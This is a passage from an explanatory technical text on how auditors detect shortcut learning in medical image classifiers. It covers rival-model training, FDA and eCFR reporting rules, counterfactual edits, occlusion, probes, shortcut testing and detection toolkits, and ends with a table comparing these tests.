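The other three attributes, ethnicity, menopausal status and type of surgery, did much less damage. Won and colleagues describe these correlations as weak or absent, but built them to be as exact as the first two. These attributes were probably harder for the models to detect in a slice than field strength or orientation.

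### Training rival models when nobody can name the cue

An auditor can't sort patients by a cue that no one has thought of. But models that fit the development data equally well using different features will disagree about some new patients, and those are likely to include discordant patients. Changing only the random seed may not produce such models, so they have to be trained to use different features.

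Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, train a set of models together and penalise each pair for having similar input gradients. If g₁ and g₂ are the gradients of two models at a training case, the penalty is

(g₁ · g₂)² / (|g₁|² |g₂|²).

This is the squared cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so it is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Two copies of the mark-only score, both with gradient (0, 1), get the full penalty. Pairing the mark-only score with a model that uses only severity, which has gradient (1, 0), gives no penalty.

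With images, the models can satisfy this penalty by each relying on a few different pixels, while still agreeing about every realistic picture. Teney and colleagues therefore add another penalty that keeps each gradient close to the directions in which real images vary. They learn these directions from unlabelled images, preferably ones like those the model will be used on.

For the scanner classifier, the unlabelled images would have to include discordant patients. In the first hospital's images, severity and the mark always vary together. With only this one direction of variation, the method could find only one independent model and would miss the ambiguity. Images from a hospital where the two do not always coincide would provide the missing direction, even without recorded diagnoses.

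The researchers tested the method on collages of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a vehicle. All four predicted the label perfectly in the training data, but only one did in each of the four tests. After training eight rival models jointly, the researchers dropped the penalties and trained each model further on the parts of the image it responded to most. The table compares ordinary training with the best of these eight models on each test.

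| Picture that still predicts the label | Ordinary training | Best of eight rivals | Model trained on this test's kind of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| House number | 50.0% | 90.9% | 92.4% |
| Clothing | About 50% | 81.4% | 80.8% |
| Vehicle | 50.0% | 67.4% | 68.6% |

With ordinary training, the model learned only the digit, the easiest of the four cues. Together, the rival models learned all four, but the researchers needed labelled test images to tell which one was best on each test.

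In an experiment with tissue slides from several hospitals, an ordinary classifier identified tumours with 68.4% accuracy at a new hospital, and the best of 12 alternatives reached 81.6%. Here too, labels for 1% of the new hospital's images, fewer than 1,000, would have been enough to choose a good classifier, because accuracy on that 1% correlated almost perfectly with accuracy on the rest (0.9987).

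Teney and colleagues use the rival models to build a better model. An auditor can also collect the cases on which the rivals disagree and send them to an expert. In the hospital with 10,000 patients, a severity rule and the mark-only rule disagree on 180 patients: the 100 sick patients without a strong mark and the 80 well patients with one. The hospital still has to gather all 10,000 images, but the expert only needs to diagnose the 180. Someone who compares those images side by side may also notice the mark and so identify the cue.

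Teney and colleagues mention two other methods, developed at about the same time as their own, that directly train a pair of models to disagree as much as possible in their predictions on outside data. They object that two models can't cover the four cues in the collages, and their experiments with real images suggest that there are often well over two usable features.

Agreement between rival models is weak evidence of safety. The function f built earlier and the mark-only score have gradients at right angles for every development patient, so this pair would incur no gradient penalty. Yet both give a sick patient with a weak mark a score of about 0.1, so an auditor comparing them would never send that patient to the expert. Patients on whom the models disagree also can't be used to estimate a model's overall sensitivity, because that sample leaves out everyone whom all the models misclassify.

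### What regulators and reporting guidelines require

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices in January 2025. As an example of confounding, the agency describes a dataset in which the same instrument imaged all the diseased patients, which is very close to the scanner mark example. It also warns that misleading correlations are particularly hard to identify when the validation data contain the same confounders as the development data.

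The FDA recommends that test data generally come from different sites than the development data, and suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. It also recommends reporting results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease variables, clinical site, imaging equipment and other relevant confounders. A subgroup doesn't have to be large enough for a statistically reliable result unless the company makes a specific claim about it. Otherwise, the FDA asks only for an effort to include "reasonable numbers" of patients.

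The guidance is not binding. It was still a draft in October 2026, when Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalising it was among the agency's top priorities for the coming 12 months.

Some software faces a stricter, binding rule. eCFR's *§ 892.2060 Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer* requires enough test cases from important subsets, such as those defined by clinically relevant confounders or by how the images were acquired, to estimate performance in each with confidence intervals. The product's labelling must also summarise results by relevant confounders, such as imaging equipment. A 2020 rule published by govinfo sets the same test-case requirement for software that moves urgent scans up the queue.

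Whether such results would expose a shortcut depends on which subgroups and measures the company reports. Suppose the strong mark appears on every image from the bedside scanner and on no others. For the 10,000 patients above, the mark-only rule gives these results by equipment:

| Equipment | Patients | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedside scanner | 1,980 | 96.0% | 100% | 0% |
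| Ordinary machine | 8,020 | 98.8% | 0% | 100% |

Reporting sensitivity and specificity by equipment is equivalent to the four-cell test and fully exposes the failure, whereas reporting accuracy by equipment hides it. The eCFR rule for cancer software gives sensitivity, specificity and receiver operating characteristic plots as examples of suitable measures, but does not specify which ones to report for each subset.

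Results by site could look equally reassuring, because the rule will do well at all three test hospitals if each sends its sickest patients to the bedside scanner. The required subsets also cover only confounders that someone has identified. A company that has never noticed a slight difference in image processing will not report results for it, and a reviewer will have no reason to request them.

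Reporting guidelines apply later, when researchers write up a study. *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies* sets out the plan for STARD-AI, which covers studies that compare an AI system's results with a reference diagnosis. It directs studies of individual risk prediction to TRIPOD-AI. *Defining a Multi-Omic, AI-Enabled Stool Screening Paradigm for Colorectal Cancer* recommends combining such guidelines with PROBAST, a tool for judging the risk of bias in a study's participants, predictors, outcomes and analysis. Fuller reporting helps readers spot a suspicious source of data, but researchers can't report on a combination of signal and shortcut that they never recorded.

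Monitoring after a product reaches the market might catch what earlier tests missed, for instance when a hospital starts using its bedside scanner for a different group of patients. The FDA draft describes plans for tracking changes in input data and performance, but the agency generally doesn't require such a plan for devices cleared as substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Monitoring also depends on hospitals learning the true diagnosis of patients the classifier labeled negative, and a sick patient sent home without further tests may not return to the same hospital.

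## Testing by changing the input or probing the model

If a hospital sends every sick patient to the bedside scanner, it has no X-rays of sick patients without the scanner's mark. An auditor can create one by erasing the mark from a sick patient's X-ray, then run the classifier again. If the score drops and the erasure changed nothing else important, the classifier relies on the mark.

### Editing only the cue

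The test with counterfactual edits has four steps:

1. Take a real image and make a copy with the cue removed, or added if it was absent. The signs of disease must stay as they were.
2. Make a control copy with a change of similar size that has nothing to do with the cue.
3. Run the classifier on the original and on both copies.
4. Repeat this for many images. Compare how far the score moves, and how often the diagnosis changes, after the edit and after the control.

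The control is needed because some classifiers change their output after almost any alteration. The test compares the classifier's outputs with each other, so it doesn't need a diagnosis for each image.

An auditor can cut a left-right marker out of one X-ray and paste it into another, but a pacemaker lies across the patient's anatomy and is harder to remove. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (Weng, Pegios and colleagues, 2023) presents FastDiME, a method that automates such edits with a diffusion model, a network that produces realistic images by gradually removing noise. FastDiME adds noise to the X-ray and then removes it in steps. At each step, a separate classifier that recognises pacemakers steers the image towards one without a pacemaker, while a penalty keeps it close to the original. Halfway through, FastDiME starts restoring every region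 that hardly differs from the original, which keeps the changes local. Editing 1,000 photographs of faces took about 45 minutes, compared with 12 hours for the method FastDiME builds on.

To check that the edits show whether a network relies on the cue, Weng and colleagues trained networks on data in which 50%, 75% or 100% of the diseased patients had the cue. They then compared each network's scores before and after the edit. The table gives the results for 100% and 50%, and the score changes for 75% fell in between.

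| Diagnosis and cue | Diseased training patients with the cue | AUC with the same link as in training | AUC with cue and disease balanced | Change in score when the cue is removed | Change in score when the cue is added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart, pacemaker | 100% | 0.98 | 0.58 | −0.40 | +0.26 |
| Enlarged heart, pacemaker | 50% | 0.72 | 0.73 | +0.01 | +0.02 |
| Collapsed lung, chest drain | 100% | 0.98 | 0.65 | −0.04 | +0.22 |
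| Collapsed lung, chest drain | 50% | 0.70 | 0.71 | +0.01 | +0.02 |
| Malignant skin lesion, ruler | 100% | 0.98 | 0.70 | −0.15 | +0.20 |
| Malignant skin lesion, ruler | 50% | 0.87 | 0.85 | +0.04 | +0.03 |

The chest drain result shows how the test can miss a shortcut. The AUC of the most biased network fell from 0.98 to 0.65 when drains no longer matched the diagnosis, yet edits meant to remove the drain lowered its score by only 0.04. One likely reason is that many of the edits failed. Pacemaker edits changed the confidence of the classifier that recognises the cue by 0.76 on average, but drain edits by only 0.22. If the drain is still visible in the edited copy, even a classifier that relies on drains can give much the same score. An auditor therefore needs to check that the cue has gone before taking a small change in score as evidence that the classifier doesn't rely on it.

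The direction of the change matters too. Pacemaker edits changed the scores of the network trained on balanced data by 0.12 on average, but the increases and decreases almost cancelled out. An auditor who recorded only the size of the changes might conclude that this network relied on pacemakers.

In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) edited a cue that affects the whole image, the direction of the X-ray beam. In a standard chest X-ray, the patient stands and the beam passes from back to front. For patients too ill to stand, it usually passes from front to back. The researchers built ten training sets in which the beam's direction predicted effusion (fluid around the lungs) with increasing strength. In the least biased set, 17.9% of back-to-front images and 9.9% of front-to-back images showed effusion. In the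 most biased set, the figures were 81.0% and 0.6%.

They trained classifiers on each set and used a generative model to produce a copy of every test image as if taken from the other view. For the control, they mirrored the original images, shifted them slightly and varied their brightness. The share of diagnoses that changed with the view rose from 11% for the least biased classifiers to 47% for the most biased, while the share that changed in the control stayed flat. The AUC on real images was between 0.72 and 0.84 at all ten levels of bias, so a developer could not have told from it that the classifiers were using the view.

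### What an edit may change by accident

An editing program may leave traces in the image or alter the signs of disease along with the cue. Suppose an auditor erases the mark from the X-ray of a patient with v = 0.9 and s = 0.9, but the program also makes the lungs look healthier, and the copy has v = 0.3 and s = 0.1. The output of a classifier that uses only severity would drop from 0.9 to 0.3, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that the classifier relied on the mark.

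A program trained only on the first hospital's images could make the opposite error. Every unmarked image in its training data shows healthy lungs, so when it removes the mark it would probably also make the lungs look healthy, giving v = 0.1 and s = 0.1. The target function and the function f built earlier both give this copy a score of 0.1. The copy would be another concordant case, so the auditor could not use it to tell the two functions apart.

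Weng and colleagues acknowledge that their generator may change signs of disease along with the cue. To reduce this risk, they train the classifier that recognises the cue only on diseased patients, so it can't mistake signs of disease for a pacemaker. The local restoration also limits such changes. But training that classifier requires diseased patients both with and without the cue. In the scanner example, every diseased patient has the cue, so an auditor would need images from another hospital or would have to erase the mark by hand.

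Xing and colleagues used separate networks to measure how well their edits preserved the disease. After a change of view, 99.6% of the images had the intended view, but only 72.6% kept their effusion status. Some of this shortfall comes from the networks' own errors, since their AUC for effusion was only 0.81 to 0.86. Even so, some edited images probably gained or lost signs of effusion, and a sound classifier should change its prediction for those. In a second experiment, the AUC of the least biased classifiers was 0.84 on real images and 0.75 on edited ones, which also suggests that the edits damaged some images.

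Mirroring and brightness changes show that the classifiers tolerate ordinary alterations, but the altered images never went through the generator, so this control doesn't address the other half of the objection. A better control would regenerate each image with its view unchanged and count how many diagnoses changed. The researchers did find that images regenerated this way were almost identical to the originals on a standard measure of visual similarity, but a classifier could still respond to traces that this measure doesn't capture.

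The rising trend is the best evidence that damage from the edits does not account for all the changed diagnoses. The same generator made the edits at every level of bias, so a constant amount of damage cannot explain a rise from 11% to 47%. A hospital with one finished classifier has only a single change rate, which is much harder to interpret. The rate is also imprecise. In the second experiment, the most biased classifiers changed 59% of their diagnoses, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between training runs.

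Xing and colleagues also tried to remove the shortcut by training classifiers on edited copies of the images. At the strongest bias, this reduced the change rate from 59% to 12%. They audited these classifiers with a differently adapted version of the generator, so that a classifier could not pass just by learning the peculiarities of one generator. On real images, however, the difference in AUC between the two views hardly narrowed (from 0.084 to 0.071), whereas duplicating the rare combinations reduced it to 0.030. These differences are uncertain, but they are a reason to confirm a good result from edited images on real discordant patients.

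### Covering the disease

An auditor who doesn't suspect a particular cue can cover the part of the image where the disease should appear. If the classifier still performs well, the rest of the image must contain something that predicts the label. In the occlusion example, f still gives a high score when severity is set to zero and the mark is strong, so this test would expose its reliance on the mark.

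*Mask of Truth* applied this test to 93,203 chest X-rays, covering either the exact outline of the lungs or a rectangle around them. Networks trained and tested with the rectangle covered had an AUC of at least 0.74 for each of five conditions. For pneumonia, the condition with the lowest AUC, a simple model using the patient's birth year, sex and X-ray view reached only 0.60, so the covered images contained more predictive information than those three facts. A radiology resident shown images with the lungs or heart region covered recognised only 2 of 35 cases of disease, one of them an enlarged heart that the cover had left visible.

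These networks never saw the covered region, so their success shows that other cues were available, but it is weaker evidence of what an ordinary network uses. Networks trained on whole images provide more direct evidence. For all five conditions, they did better with the lungs covered than with only the lungs visible. For most conditions, their AUC fell sharply only once the cover was large enough to hide most of the image.

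Some of that performance may come from real signs of disease. Fluid around the lungs can lie outside their outline, and the heart is visible between them. Performance was considerably better on images showing the whole rectangle, which includes these areas, than on lung-only images. A covered image is also unlike anything in the network's training data, so a fall in AUC may partly reflect the unfamiliar input.

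The test gave a different result for glaucoma, an eye disease that doctors diagnose from the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. The AUC was 0.68 with the whole photograph, 0.78 with only the disc and 0.58 without it, as one would expect from networks that use the disc. But the networks were also sensitive to the size of the disc, which is not itself a sign of glaucoma. When the researchers slightly enlarged the visible area for one class only, the AUC of the disc-only network rose to 1.0. Covering the disc could not reveal this because the misleading cue was inside the covered region, as a chest drain would be in an X-ray.

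### Reading an attribute from the image

Networks can accurately predict personal characteristics from medical images. The networks that Xing and colleagues used for evaluation identified a patient's sex from NIH chest X-rays with an AUC of 0.995 and estimated age with an average error of about five years. These networks were trained to predict sex and age, but networks trained only to diagnose disease also pick up such information.

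Auditors usually use a probe to test whether a network encodes an attribute. They freeze the network, replace its last layer and train the new layer to predict the attribute. If the new layer succeeds, the network encodes the attribute. *Identifying biases in a multicenter MRI database for Parkinson's disease classification* describes such a test on brain scans for attributes including sex and scanner.

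Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, probed chest X-ray networks for age. Guessing the average age for everyone gave an average error of 13.6 years. A probe on a network trained to detect effusion reduced this to 11.9 years, and a network trained directly on age reached 6.4. The effusion network therefore weakly encoded age. The paper cites earlier work by Gichoya and colleagues that found the same for race.

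Finding that a network encodes the mark doesn't show that its score depends on the mark, because the last layer may not use that information. Suppose the second-to-last layer holds severity and the mark as two separate numbers, and the last layer gives severity a weight of 1 and the mark a weight of 0. A probe can read the mark perfectly, but changing the mark has no effect on the score.

A probe is even less informative when signal and shortcut always coincide. A network that encodes only severity will also appear to encode the mark, because the two have the same value in every development patient. The auditor would need patients in whom they differ to discover that the probe was detecting severity.

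Boland and colleagues (2024), in *There Are No Shortcuts to Anywhere Worth Going*, looked for the layers where a shortcut's features appear by measuring how early in the network the prediction for an image settles. They found that a shortcut's visual complexity, the depth at which its features appear and the model's reliance on it are correlated. This helps locate a shortcut, but the auditor still has to measure how it affects the output.

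Vigneshwaran, Stanley and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Shortcut Utilization in Deep Learning Disease Classification Through Counterfactual Analysis*, tested for shortcut use by editing the network's internal activations instead of the image. Their classifier distinguished 426 people with Parkinson's disease from 409 healthy people, using brain scans from nine sites. A generative model estimated what the activations in the second-to-last layer would have been without information about the site. With those activations, the classifier's AUC fell from 0.74 to 0.65. Removing information about sex in the same way changed the AUC by only 0.004.

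The researchers conclude that the classifier used site, but not sex, as a shortcut. The evidence about site depends on how cleanly the generative model separated site from disease. If patients at some sites were more severely ill, removing site could also remove real signs of Parkinson's. The result for sex has a different weakness, because an AUC can stay the same while individual scores change, for instance if relying on sex makes predictions better for some patients and worse for others. Counting changed diagnoses, as Xing and colleagues did, would help rule that out.

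### Shortcut testing

Age is a difficult attribute to audit because it affects the risk of many diseases, so some use of it may be legitimate. Brown and colleagues count an effect of age as a shortcut if it makes the model less fair without considerably improving its performance. Their test varies how strongly a network encodes age and checks whether the performance gap between younger and older patients changes with it:

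1. Give the diagnostic network a second output that predicts age from the same internal representation.
2. Train many versions, changing how much the age output influences that representation. A positive setting strengthens the encoding of age. A negative one reverses the training signal, which makes age harder to read.
3. Freeze each version and measure its encoding with a new probe.
4. Measure how sensitivity and the false-positive rate change with age. The researchers average the sizes of these two trends into one number, which is zero when neither rises or falls with age. A value of 0.01 means that performance differs by about 10.5% per decade of life.
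5. Discard versions that perform too poorly, and test whether encoding and the performance gap rise and fall together in the rest.

For each task, Brown and colleagues trained 125 networks, using 25 settings with five random starts each. They ran the test on the original effusion data, on a version that exaggerated the age difference between patients with and without effusion, and on a version that balanced age across the two groups. They also tested a skin-condition model's performance on acne. The table gives the correlation between the probe's error and the performance gap. A larger error means weaker encoding, so a negative correlation indicates shortcut learning.

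| Data | Difference in average age between patients with and without the condition | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original | 3.1 years | −0.22 | 0.016 |
| Effusion, exaggerated | 11.2 years | −0.67 | Below 0.001 |
| Effusion, balanced | About zero | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Acne | 18.6 years | −0.18 | 0.075 |

The effusion results also give direct evidence that a network can encode age without relying on it heavily. Among networks whose probes predicted age with an error of 8.5 to 9.5 years, performance differed by 1.6% per decade after training on balanced data but by 47% per decade after training on exaggerated data. These networks encoded age about equally well, so a probe alone could not have distinguished the fair ones from the unfair ones.

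Overall performance would not have been a better guide. Age helped to predict the label in the exaggerated data, so the AUC was slightly higher than with the original data (0.901 against 0.882). Weakening the encoding of age roughly halved the performance gap and slightly lowered the AUC.

The researchers also tested the encoding of race in networks that detect an enlarged heart in CheXpert X-rays. They measured encoding by the probe's AUC, which is higher when encoding is stronger, and found that it rose with unfairness, with a correlation of 0.47. Some versions of the network were fairer than the original and performed just as well, so in this case reliance on race could apparently be reduced without hurting performance.

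Shortcut learning did not explain the model's unfairness on acne. The model was much less sensitive to acne in older patients, but changing how strongly it encoded age did not systematically change this gap. Without that test, an auditor would probably have blamed a shortcut for the gap, because acne is far more common in young people and the model encoded age strongly. Brown and colleagues suggest other possible causes, such as too few examples from a group, differences in how the condition looks, or less reliable labels.

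The contrast is less sharp than the p-values suggest, because the correlation for acne was −0.18, close to the −0.22 that counted as evidence of shortcut learning in the original effusion data. Age may therefore have contributed a little to the acne gap. The researchers' more cautious wording, that encoding does not appear to be the main source of the unfairness, fits these correlations better than a claim of no shortcut.

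Shortcut testing examines a training procedure, so a hospital that has bought a finished model can't apply it without retraining the model. It detects whether a shortcut is present but doesn't measure how much harm the shortcut does. When subgroups are small, the performance gap can be too noisy to use.

Like disentanglement, it fails when signal and shortcut coincide exactly, because suppressing the mark also suppresses severity. The developer could not compute the performance gap either, because both discordant cells are empty.

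### Searching for cues that nobody has named

Most of these tests start with a suspected cue, but Reveal2Revise, which Pahde and colleagues extended, is meant to find cues without prior knowledge. Its four stages are to reveal possible biases, model how the network represents them, revise the network to stop using them, and evaluate it again.

In the first stage, software looks for images with unusual explanations or for unusual features inside the network, and a person decides whether they reflect a real sign of disease. Once someone has identified a few images with an artefact, such as a ruler, the software finds a direction in the network's activations that separates them from images without it. If h is this direction and a(x) is the list of activations for image x, the bias score is

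bias score = h · a(x).

A high score suggests that the image contains the artefact. To save labelling work, the software ranks the remaining images by this score and a person checks those near the top. The corrected labels then give a better direction for the next round. Pahde and colleagues report identifying and mitigating both naturally occurring and planted artefacts in four datasets, which covered skin lesions, the digestive tract, chest X-rays and heart recordings.

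The basic bias score measures encoding, because it doesn't depend on how the network later uses the activations. Pahde and colleagues also describe a version that uses each activation's relevance to the prediction, which comes closer to measuring reliance. Both versions need someone to recognise the artefact.

If the disease and the mark coincided exactly, the bias direction would also mix the two. Suppose a network's activations are just severity (v) and the strength of the mark (s). In the development data, both are higher by the same amount in images with a strong mark, so the direction that separates those images from the rest is about (0.71, 0.71). The seriously ill man without a strong mark (v = 0.8, s = 0.1) then gets a bias score of 0.64, while a healthy patient with an equally weak mark (v = 0.1, s = 0.1) gets 0.14, entirely because of the difference in disease severity.

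*SHORTKIT-ML* combines many existing detection methods in one software package. The auditor supplies the network's internal representations, the diagnoses and a recorded attribute such as sex. The package tests whether the representations contain information about the attribute that the diagnosis does not explain, and reports how many of the methods detected it. The auditor can therefore check any recorded attribute, even one that nobody suspects of being a shortcut.

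To test how well the methods detected a known shortcut, the developers created artificial representations and made some of the values differ between two groups. With a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, 5 of the 12 methods raised an alarm. At 0.5, 7 or 8 did, and at 0.8 and above, 8 did. Three methods always raised an alarm, even when the groups did not differ, and four never did in these tests, so only the other five responded to the strength of the shortcut. Requiring at least seven methods to agree eliminated the false alarms but also missed the weakest shortcut.

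On real chest X-rays, the package applied 13 methods to representations from several networks. Between 6 and 8 methods detected sex in CheXpert, and 5 or 6 did in MIMIC-CXR. Excluding the three methods that always raise an alarm leaves 3 to 5 of 10 in CheXpert and 2 or 3 of 10 in MIMIC-CXR. Within each network, exactly the same methods flagged age and race, which the developers attribute partly to reducing each result to a yes or no. The findings are evidence that the networks encode these attributes but do not establish that any diagnosis depends on them.

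The definition of a shortcut also creates a problem in the scanner example. If both inputs are binary, everyone with the disease has the mark and nobody else does, so the diagnosis fully determines the mark and leaves no further information for the package to detect. If the inputs are graded, the mark varies among sick patients, but always together with severity. The package's results would then give as much reason to suspect a network that used only severity as one that used only the mark.

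### Comparison of the tests

The table compares these tests with three from earlier. The function f is the classifier, and the first hospital's patients are the development data. "Weights" includes access to a model's gradients or internal activations.

| Test | Needs a named cue? | Needs discordant patients? | Needs the weights? | Result for f | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out development cases | No | No | No | Perfect score | Any shortcut that always coincides with the signal |
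| Input gradients on development cases | No | No | Yes | Correct gradient for every patient | Reliance that appears only away from those cases |
| Performance in each of the four cells | Yes | Yes | No | Fails on clearly discordant patients | Cues that nobody recorded |
| Edited images | Yes | Not for the test itself, but the editing program may need them | No | Score falls from 0.9 to 0.11 when the mark weakens from 0.9 to 0.1 | Reliance hidden by failed or very small edits |
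| Covering the disease | No, but needs the location of the disease | No | No | Score stays at 0.89 with severity set to zero | Cues inside the covered region |
| Probe for encoding | Yes | Yes, to separate the mark from severity | Yes | Mark is readable, as it would be from severity alone | Whether the model uses the cue |
| Removing an attribute from the activations | Yes | Yes, to separate the mark from severity | Yes | Cannot remove the mark without removing severity | Reliance that leaves the AUC unchanged |
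| Shortcut testing | Yes | Yes | Yes, and retraining | No result, because the performance gap cannot be computed | Causes of unfairness other than the chosen attribute |
| Reveal2Revise | No, but a person must recognise it | Yes, to separate the mark from severity | Yes | Finds a direction that mixes severity and the mark | Artefacts that people do not recognise |
| *SHORTKIT-ML* | Yes, as a recorded attribute | Yes, to separate the mark from severity | Internal representations only | Cannot separate reliance on the mark from use of severity | Whether the diagnosis depends on the attribute |
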